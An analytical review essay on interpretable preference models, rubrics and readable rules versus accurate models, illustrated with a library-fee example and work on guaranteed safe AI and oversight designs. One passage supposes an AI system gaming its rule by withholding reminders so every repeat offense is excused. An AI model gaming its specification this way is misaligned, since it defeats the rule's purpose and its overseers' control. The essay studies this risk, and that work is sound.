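*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula as the executor. The method converts each response in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one embedding from the other. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then expresses the difference using 32 features, about four of which are active for any given pair. A language model looks at pairs where a feature is strong and describes the feature in a few words, such as "uses emojis". A statistical model then gives each feature a weight and adds up the weighted features to predict which response the person chose.

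They applied this to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, and measured fit with a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The features scored 0.672 on average and a reward model 0.766, so the features captured about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

However, these predictions use the features' numerical values, not the descriptions. When a language model applied the descriptions to new pairs, its answers correlated with the features at only 0.33 on average. Although the weights are explicit, the descriptions only approximate the features, so someone predicting choices from the descriptions alone would probably do worse than 0.672.

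There is good evidence that the features capture something real, though. Some annotators had explained their choices in writing, and 60% of these explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. Movva and colleagues also compared the top ten features with the top ten principles from Inverse Constitutional AI on each of five datasets. They found that 43 of the 50 features helped predict choices to a statistically significant degree, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles did at least as well on one dataset, which concerned safety.

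The most useful discovery came from Chatbot Arena, where a refusal lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. People often chose toxic content over a response that had correctly refused to produce it. Movva and colleagues flipped the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the corrected data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%), and its other abilities did not measurably decline. The readable description led directly to this correction, which would have been hard to find by looking at a reward model's weights.

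A readable feature can also mislead. In another dataset, emphasizing sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points. The examples suggested that this was because sustainability had nothing to do with what the users had asked. The feature's description and weight were easy to understand but left out that context. Without it, a reader might conclude that the annotators didn't care about the environment, even though 75% of them described themselves as centrist or left-leaning.

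Other researchers build readable features into the reward model itself. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) describes a model that works with named concepts such as helpfulness and correctness. Its structure is clear, but "helpfulness" is as open to interpretation as many principles are. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), GPT-4o describes the features afterwards, based on texts that activate them. *SparseRM* (2025) lists the ten most prominent features in a model that selects truthful answers. Only four are directly about judging whether a statement is correct, so a reader would have to guess what the other six contribute.

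### Rubrics and the judge's own knowledge

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 extracts rubrics, which are lists of grading criteria. In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a rubric for one pair of responses at a time, checks whether a judge using it picks the response people preferred, and revises the rubric if not. An algorithm then selects criteria that differ as much as possible in meaning, and the system groups them under five headings. After 70 pairs, more pairs added little.

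The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks for judges.

| Judge | No criteria | Principles from Inverse Constitutional AI | Learned rubrics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.8% | 84.5% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.5% | 83.5% | 86.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.3% | 87.8% | 88.9% |

With rubrics, Qwen3-8B beat a reward model of similar size trained on 26 million pairs, which averaged 82.0%. Xie and colleagues conclude that preferences are highly compressible, because 70 pairs were enough. But Qwen3-8B scored 81.8% without any criteria, so the rubrics added less than three points. The rubrics are short because the judge, Qwen3-8B, already contains most of what it needs, and a fair measure of compression would have to count the judge too. The best reward model in the comparison averaged 90.9%, higher than any judge with rubrics.

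*CDRRM* (2026) and *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which deals with generated images, also keep only rubrics that lead a judge to the choice people made. This check removes rubrics that contradict the data, but it can't show that a remaining rubric caused the verdict, because the judge might have made the same choice without it. Comparing the judge's verdicts with and without each rubric would be a better test.

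*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) deals with the executor by fitting a weight for each rubric, so a reader can see which rubrics affected a verdict and by how much. In the library example, the fitted weights for brevity and clear instructions would determine the choice between the two replies. A judge still has to apply each rubric, because the weights don't define what counts as brief.

Readable descriptions also let people correct a model's account of their preferences. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes what a preference model has inferred in ordinary language that people can edit. In one condition with moral dilemmas, feedback from real participants improved predictions by 2.3 percentage points, compared with 5.7 for simulated participants. The smaller gain may be because real people consistently overstate or understate how much some considerations matter to them.

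### Disagreement or lost content?

The judges that Clifford and colleagues tested failed to reconstruct about 35% of choices. Some of these choices are unpredictable because people disagree with one another and sometimes with themselves. *VISTA* (2026) includes an extreme example, in which simulated people's choices between food suggestions involve a lot of randomness. Even with each person's exact tastes, a method could predict only 66% of their choices, so a score of 65% would be close to the best possible.

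With real people, researchers can estimate the limit by having several annotators judge the same pairs. Suppose two randomly chosen annotators agree on a share a of the pairs. The best possible prediction of a random annotator's choices, without knowing who the annotator is, then has an accuracy between

a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

If the agreement rate a is 65%, the limit is between 65% and 77%. It is 65% if everyone agrees on 30% of the pairs and opinion is evenly divided on the rest. It is 77% if every pair divides people 77 to 23. A constitution that reconstructs 65% of choices could therefore be at the limit or as much as 12 points below it. How opinion divides is also difficult to estimate with only a few annotators per pair. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) examines this problem for labels of emotions in text.

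Clifford and colleagues don't report how often people agreed on their test pairs, so we can't calculate even this range for their results. But if a reward model predicts choices better than the principles do, the data must contain information that the principles lack. In the study by Movva and colleagues, the features covered 34% of the distance between guessing and perfect prediction. The reward model covered another 19%, which must be content that the features lost. The remaining 47% could be disagreement or content that both the features and the reward model missed. Disagreement is probably a large part of it, because on their largest dataset a reward model with 8 billion parameters did hardly better than one with 3 billion (68.7% and 68.6% accuracy). But both models learned from the same choices, so they may have missed the same patterns.

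As in the Moral Machine data, some disagreement reflects real differences between people. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates mistakes, such as lapses of attention, from differences that come from people's beliefs and experiences. In one dataset, Movva and colleagues found that the most divisive feature was whether a response used paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most people preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. When they adjusted the weight on this one feature for each annotator, using up to 16 of the annotator's conversations, the score for predicting the remaining choices rose by about 0.01.

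Findeis and colleagues found larger differences between groups. They studied PRISM annotators born in one region who had favored a particular chatbot, and the resulting principles were mostly about preferring concise answers. These principles reconstructed 77% of the group's choices, while principles from a group born elsewhere reconstructed only 50% of them. The 77% is probably too high, because the study used the same 30 choices to write the principles and to test them. Asking the same people to judge the same pairs again a few weeks later would help to separate inconsistency within each person from disagreement between people. If they reversed many of their choices, no constitution could have predicted them reliably. If they repeated their choices but still disagreed with one another, separate constitutions could capture preferences that a shared one leaves out.

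## Should an AI system act on the accurate model or on the readable rule?

Suppose the library lets an AI system decide which fees to waive. The system could act on Model A, which matches 96% of the librarian's decisions, or on Rule C, which matches 94% and fits in a few sentences. Rudin argues that readable models are often about as accurate as complex ones, and where that is true, the system would not have to choose between accuracy and readability. But here Model A and Rule C disagree about borrowers who come in at 5:45.

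People who favor the accurate model argue that human values are detailed, that a simple rule leaves out things that matter, and that these omissions do more harm when a capable system pursues the rule. People who favor the readable rule argue that others can audit, contest, learn and follow it, and can predict how it will apply in a new situation.

### How much of the detail matters?

Norms contain a lot of detail. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, point out that even deciding whether a driver broke a speed limit can depend on visibility and on whether children were nearby. The reward models that Movva and colleagues tested predicted people's choices better than readable features did, so preference data also contain detail that short descriptions miss.

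But some of the detail in behavior comes from mistakes and bad habits, such as the preference for toxic answers over correct refusals in the Chatbot Arena data. A model can therefore predict people's choices very well and still be a poor guide to what they would defend. Model A may be more accurate than Rule C only because it predicts the librarian's lapses.

### What a simple rule costs, and to whom

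The claim that simple rules drop what matters has a mathematical version. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, study a college, employer or lender that ranks applicants and admits those at the top. They make these assumptions:

- Every applicant has a set of features x and belongs to an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group D.
- An applicant's true value f(x) depends on the features alone, so group membership makes no difference once the features are known.
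- The better the features, the more common they are in group A relative to group D. If μ is the share of all applicants with given features and group, then f(x) > f(x′) implies μ(x, A)/μ(x, D) > μ(x′, A)/μ(x′, D).
- Different sets of applicants don't have the same average value by coincidence.
- A simple rule sorts applicants into cells by checking some features and ignoring others, as a short decision tree does. Everyone in a cell gets the cell's average value as a score, and at least one cell mixes applicants of different value.

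They judge a rule by its efficiency, meaning the average value of the people admitted, and its equity, meaning the share of those people who come from group D. In their first theorem, they prove that for every simple rule, some more complex rule does at least as well on both measures however many places there are, and strictly better on both for some number of places.

The following example has the same structure as one of theirs, but the numbers are invented. Applicants with both strong grades and a strong essay have a value of 1, and everyone else has a value close to 0.

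| Applicants | Group A | Group D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong grades and strong essay | 720 | 20 |
| Strong grades only | 180 | 80 |
| Strong essay only | 80 | 180 |
| Neither | 20 | 720 |

A college that ignores essays puts the 1,000 applicants with strong grades in one cell. Their average value is about 0.74, and 10% of them come from group D. If the college has 500 places and first admits the 20 applicants from group D who have both strengths, then draws the rest from the other 980, the average value of those admitted rises to about 0.745 and group D's share to 11.8%. The general proof similarly relies on separately ranking members of group D who are better than their cell's average, or members of group A who are worse.

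The second theorem concerns simplified rules that ignore group membership. Adding group membership to such a rule makes it more efficient and less equitable. Among applicants with strong grades, the average value is about 0.8 in group A and 0.2 in group D, so a college that cares only about efficiency has a reason to admit group A first. If the college read the essays, group membership would add no information. Kleinberg and Mullainathan connect this with a field experiment by Agan and Starr on laws that stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. Racial disparities in callbacks grew after the laws took effect, possibly because employers used race to guess the missing information.

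The theorems support the most accurate model less than they may seem to. The first shows that some complex rule is better, but that rule need not be the full model. With 740 places, a college that used both grades and essays would admit exactly the applicants with both strengths, but group D's share would be 2.7%, compared with 10% under grades alone. The improved rule in the example also uses group membership, which the law may forbid.

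The assumption about disadvantage matters too, because a lower average in group D isn't enough. In another of the paper's examples, group A averages 0.1816 and group D averages 0.174, but group D has more of the very best applicants, and one simple rule can't be improved on both measures.

The main limitation in applying the theorems to the library is that f stands for true value, while Model A predicts what the librarian did. If people with daytime jobs mostly come in just before closing, Model A treats them worse than Rule C does, and the theorems don't justify that. They do support keeping the hospital exception that Rule B leaves out, because without it people who were ill can't show that they deserve a waiver.

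### What happens when a system pursues the rule?

A slightly wrong rule does limited damage if a system only applies it to requests as they come in. It can do much more damage if the system also influences which situations arise. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) bases this concern on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper concludes that a specification may need to be highly accurate when a system is good at planning.

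For example, Rule C waives a repeat offense if the library never sent a reminder. Suppose the AI system also sends the reminders, and its developers reward it for keeping borrowers happy. It could stop sending reminders, and Rule C would then excuse every repeat offense.

This is a good argument against using Rule C as a target, but a weaker one for using Model A. The librarian's record contains no period when somebody deliberately withheld reminders, so Model A's predictions of what she would do then are untested. Its 96% accuracy is for ordinary requests. A capable system could also find mistakes among Model A's hundreds of weights, and they would be harder for anyone else to notice.

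Dalrymple and colleagues also require that a system be able to satisfy a safety specification completely, so that it gains nothing by doing more. "Send a reminder before charging" meets this requirement, but "make borrowers as happy as possible" doesn't, because the system could always try to make them happier. A short rule is therefore less dangerous when it limits what a system may do than when it gives the system a quantity to maximize.

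### Can people catch the mistakes in a rule they can read?

The apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues are direct evidence against assuming that people correct a model's mistakes better when they can see how it works. In three of the four experiments, seeing the model's workings made people worse at correcting its biggest mistakes. In the first two, people who saw the workings of the eight-input model did worst on several measures, including their own price estimates.

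In the third experiment, however, participants estimated every price before they learned anything about the model, and those who then saw its workings corrected its mistakes about as well as those who didn't. In the earlier experiments, people first guessed what the model would predict, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that this guess influenced people's own estimates. They suggest that people should record a judgment before seeing the model's, and that a system should hide its workings until someone asks for them.

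Readability did help the researchers. They could see that the model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so they knew it would misprice an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. An auditor with time to study a rule is in a similar position, while a clerk who handles one case after another is more like the participants. The experiments therefore undermine the claim that a readable rule makes everyday supervision reliable, but not the claim that it helps an audit. The experiments also tested only one kind of model, on members of the public.

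Newer studies support the same conclusion. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, most people could not name the feature behind the answers they were predicting, even with correct explanations. Readable code helped Lee and colleagues explain a counting mistake, but only after an automatic search had found it.

Because of the fidelity-accuracy dilemma, an audit of a rule is only reliable if the system acts on that rule rather than on a neural network that the rule approximates. This is a reason to act on the readable rule instead of only publishing it as an explanation.

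Being able to predict a rule's verdict in a new situation is also less of an advantage if the verdict is bad. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) quotes the constitution that Anthropic published for its models in 2026, which says that clear rules are predictable and easy to evaluate but can work out badly when someone follows them rigidly in a situation nobody anticipated, and that judgment adapts better. Predicting the verdict also requires knowing who or what will apply the rule, because language models can reach different verdicts from the same written principles.

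### Rules that people have to learn

Rules meant to change what people do work only if people know them. Kaplow (1995), in *A Model of the Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules*, argued that complex rules control behavior better because they distinguish acts with different consequences, but are harder to learn and apply. Some people will therefore choose not to learn them.

In an invented example, a firm's waste is equally likely to be harmless or to cause $100 of damage, and finding out which costs $10. Under a simple rule, the firm pays $50 for any discharge. Under a detailed rule, it pays $100 for discharging harmful waste and nothing for discharging harmless waste. The firm gains b from discharging, where b is less than $100.

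Under the detailed rule, a firm that doesn't test its waste can expect to gain b − 50 from discharging. A firm that tests will discharge only if the waste is harmless, so it can expect b/2 − 10. Testing is the best choice when b is between $20 and $80. Firms that would gain less don't discharge, and firms that would gain more discharge without testing. The detail is useful to firms in the middle. If b is $40, the firm would not discharge under the simple rule, but under the detailed one it gains $10 on average and does no damage. If testing cost more than $25, no firm would test, so the detail would not be useful.

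So a rule isn't necessarily too complex just because most people ignore it. In *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997), Kaplow gives the example of complicated rules about routes for hazardous cargo. Most drivers never learn these rules, but the few who need them because they regularly carry such cargo do learn them.

An AI system lowers Kaplow's cost of applying a detailed rule because a computer can check a hundred exceptions with very little computation, although someone still has to establish the facts, such as whether the borrower was in hospital. People's cost of learning the rule stays the same unless they can ask the system in advance. *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes how detailed a law is from whether people learn its content before or after they act. To a borrower who can't see it, Model A is a very detailed law that she discovers only when she gets her answer. If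 the library's website showed her beforehand whether she would have to pay, she could plan around Model A without seeing its weights, but she still couldn't argue that one of them was unfair.

Some parts of a rule don't need to influence behavior. The hospital exception works even if nobody has heard of it, because people don't plan a hospital stay around a late fee. The charge for a second offense, however, encourages punctuality only if borrowers expect it. The parts of a rule that people must learn can therefore be kept short, while the parts that matter only once a case comes up can be more detailed.

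Detail also affects who has power. In *The Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules*, Epstein (2006) defends simple traditional rules partly because they restrain officials, whose motives and abilities are also open to question. With an AI system, this concern applies to whoever can adjust the model. If someone at the library changed one of Model A's weights, borrowers would be unlikely to notice, but they could all see a new exception in Rule C.

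### Is a readable rule easier to game?

People who know a rule can arrange their affairs to fit its wording. Kaplow notes that taxpayers devise complicated schemes to get around simple tax laws. A more complex law may therefore be unavoidable, and can even save money overall if it makes the schemes pointless. Some evidence of this comes from France, which introduced simplified tax regimes for self-employed people with incomes below certain thresholds. In *Tax Simplicity and Heterogeneous Learning*, Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues found many people bunched just below the thresholds in French income tax returns. Tax evasion played a significant role in the move to these regimes. However, a regime can be simple because it requires fewer records, which makes evasion easier even if nobody reads the rules closely.

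People can change their behavior in response to a rule without gaming it. A borrower who returns books on time to avoid a charge is doing what the library wants, while one who uses his daughter's card to get another "first offense" is gaming the rule. The difference depends on whether the rule's condition still tracks what the library cares about once people know the rule, and on how easily they can fake meeting that condition.

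Hiding the rule gives limited protection. Regular borrowers would soon notice that Model A's decisions are more lenient in the morning, and coming in earlier is easier than forging a hospital letter. A secret model also favors people who are able to experiment with it, while a published rule is equally available to honest borrowers. The case for secrecy is strongest when a rule relies on conditions that are easy to fake and hard to replace, such as a signal used to detect fraud.

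### Norms that people can see at work

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use "legibility" differently, to mean whether members of a group can tell that its norms are still in force. They distinguish important rules, which directly benefit someone else, from "silly rules", which don't. Their example is the Awá people of Brazil, whose men make arrows using only dark feathers and keep them warm in smoke. An observer who wanted the shortest account of how to make a working arrow would leave such practices out. But others mocked the one man who used bright feathers and much longer arrows, which shows that these practices were norms.

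To see what silly rules might be for, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 agents. In each interaction, a bystander either punishes violations or doesn't. If the interaction concerns an important rule, another agent gains 1 when the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 otherwise. Ignoring the small amount that punishers lose by signaling that they will act, staying in the group is therefore worthwhile only if more than half of its members are punishers. Silly rules add interactions in which agents can find out who punishes without risking a loss.

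When the agents already had a good idea of the share of punishers, silly rules only lowered their payoffs. When the agents became uncertain, silly rules helped, provided that signaling reduced payoffs only slightly. In groups where 60% were punishers and 90% of interactions concerned silly rules, about 75% of the groups survived 250 rounds, counting only important interactions, and they kept about 50 members on average. Groups with few silly rules lost more members and collapsed more often. When only 40% were punishers, and leaving was therefore the right decision, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extended the idea to agents that learn by trial and error.

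The agents in these simulations are very simple, but extra rules made the state of the group easier to read, which weakens the connection between legible norms and short rules. The lesson for an AI system is to make its enforcement visible. If the library's system settles every request in a private message, borrowers can't tell whether anyone still enforces the fee policy, however readable the policy is. Publishing anonymized decisions would help, whether the system used Model A or Rule C.

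Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn against treating every enforced rule as equally important. When following all the rules would require major sacrifices, a system should compromise on the silly ones first. A list of readable rules needs to include these priorities, because a reader can't work them out from the rules' wording.

### Three ways to use both

A system can use both the accurate model and the readable rule. It can act on the model within readable limits, or act on the rule and refer cases to a person when the model disagrees. It can also remain uncertain about which rule is right and ask. The table shows what each design would do with a first offense at 5:45, for which Model A would refuse a waiver and Rule C would grant one.

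| Design | At first | If the librarian's refusals were lapses | If they were part of her rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A alone | Refuses | Keeps repeating her lapses | Keeps following her rule |
| Rule C alone | Waives | Does what she meant to do | Keeps breaking her rule |
| Model A within readable limits | Refuses, unless a limit excludes the time of day | Repeats her lapses until someone adds that limit | Follows her rule |
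| Rule C with referrals | Sends the case to a person | The person confirms Rule C | The person adds a fourth exception |
| Uncertainty and questions | Asks, if the answer is worth the trouble | Starts to waive | Starts to refuse |

### The accurate model within readable limits

Dalrymple and colleagues propose an ambitious version of the first design, in which the AI system can remain unreadable. A world model predicts the effects of the system's actions, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system will stay within the specification or puts an upper bound on the probability that it won't.

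"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which would cover everything people want in every context. Written principles that a black-box AI interprets are at level 2. At level 5, an AI writes the specification, but people audit every part of it.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) separates verifying that a system meets its specification from validating that the specification is desirable. This distinction explains why the limits should be readable even when the system isn't. A verifier could prove that the library's system never charges someone who was in hospital, but people have to decide whether that is the right limit.

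People can audit each part without understanding the whole, as the readable but mostly false norms in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulation showed. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could criticize proposed specifications and find cases where two candidate specifications differ. Auditors could then judge concrete cases as well as read the text.

Critics mostly attack the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers formally verified software on the Perseverance Mars lander, which guaranteed that the code was free of certain faults but not that the lander would land safely. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the related objection that the framework moves the problem, because someone now has to show that the world model matches the world.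 Better automated proof doesn't answer either objection, because a flawless proof can still rest on an inaccurate model.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a world model can be correct without being exact. For example, it might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which is enough if the specification requires nothing more. While the system runs, a monitor can compare events with the model's predictions and switch to a more cautious backup if they differ. This answer is reasonable where engineers know which quantities matter and can bound them, but less convincing for harms that depend on how people react.

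Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible for a model of human behavior to be both interpretable and highly accurate. They propose a world model that allows for a set of possible behaviors, and they require the system to be safe under all of them. This keeps the model readable, but the verifier can approve fewer actions as the set gets wider.

Limits on the library's decisions are easier to check, because a program can test "no charge before a reminder" against the library's records. A limit such as "don't discourage children from reading" concerns effects on people, so checking it requires the kind of world model that the critics doubt.

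Another weakness of this design is that readable limits only protect against failures people anticipated. Suppose the limits protect hospital patients and require a reminder before any charge. Model A could still be stricter near closing time, refusing first offenses at 5:45 for years, without violating either limit. To prevent this, someone has to write "the time of day must not affect the decision", and they will only think of it if they already know about the pattern.

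### The readable rule, with disagreements referred to a person

In the second design, the accurate model makes no decisions and only detects cases that may need attention. Agrawal and colleagues similarly used a neural network to find principles missing from their model of moral judgments.

If Model A and Rule C differ only in the last half hour, when one request in twenty arrives, they differ on between 2% and 5% of all requests. With 20 requests a day, a person would have to review at most one a day. After a week or two, the reviewer would probably notice that the cases all came from the same half hour, and could ask the librarian whether she meant to be stricter then. If she endorsed the strictness, the library could add an exception to Rule C that borrowers could read. If she rejected it, the library could stop referring these cases for review.

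The result depends on how the review works. If the librarian reviews the requests at 5:45, she may repeat the lapse the review is supposed to catch, so it would be better to ask her the next morning. The results of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that she should see the facts first, with any unusual ones marked, and give her own answer before she learns what Rule C and Model A recommend.

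Referrals can't reveal mistakes that the rule and the model share. Rule C departs from the librarian's decisions on 6% of requests and Model A on 4%. If they disagree on 2% to 5% of requests, they both depart from her decisions on the same 2.5% to 4% of requests, and no one reviews those. Some of these departures are noise, but others may involve facts that neither uses. To find shared mistakes, the library would also need to review a random sample of requests.

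This design takes a lot of human attention if the rule is poor, because the model will constantly disagree with it. A machine could handle some of the exceptions. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) treats simple rules as stored results of a longer process of working out what the people affected would agree to. When a rule no longer fits, the system goes back to that process. For example, a sign reserving a road for emergency vehicles may no longer serve its purpose once the emergency is over. This saves human attention, but the system decides when a rule stops applying, so people can no longer predict its decisions by reading the rule.

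### Keeping several rules in play and asking

Stuart Russell has argued for machines that assist people while remaining uncertain about what those people want. Dalrymple and colleagues, including Russell, describe a formal version called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and a machine play a game in which both receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The machine can do well only by learning from the person, and the person has a reason to teach it. The hope is that such a machine will accept correction instead of pursuing a fixed goal.

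In the library example, let p be the probability that the librarian's rule includes being strict at closing time. Suppose a wrong waiver loses 4 points, a wrong refusal loses 10, and asking the librarian loses 1. The expected loss is then 4p for waiving and 10(1 − p) for refusing. If the librarian's answer would settle the matter, asking has the lowest expected loss when p is between 0.25 and 0.9.

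Suppose the system starts at p = 0.5 and trusts the librarian's answer to be right 95% of the time. If she answers that she should have let the borrower off, p falls to 0.05. Waiving now has an expected loss of 0.2, so the system waives such fees and stops asking. If she defends the refusal, p rises to 0.95 and the system refuses. Either way, it reaches the right policy after one question.

This result depends on the 95% figure. A system that took seriously every pair of planner and reward that Armstrong and Mindermann allow would learn nothing about the librarian's goals from her answer. The system therefore has to assume something about when people's answers reveal what they want, rather than remain uncertain over all compatible rules. Dalrymple and colleagues note that many of the difficulties of learning rewards from behavior also apply to this approach.

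Someone also has to decide how much a wrong refusal matters compared with a question to the librarian. If the developers think it matters less, the system will refuse people at 5:45 without ever asking her. Borrowers who want to know whether the system will refuse them can't read p, or the thousands of similar probabilities that a real system would hold, but they could read the questions. If the library published each question, such as "Does the time of day matter?", with the librarian's answer, each one would add a line to a rule that borrowers could learn and dispute.
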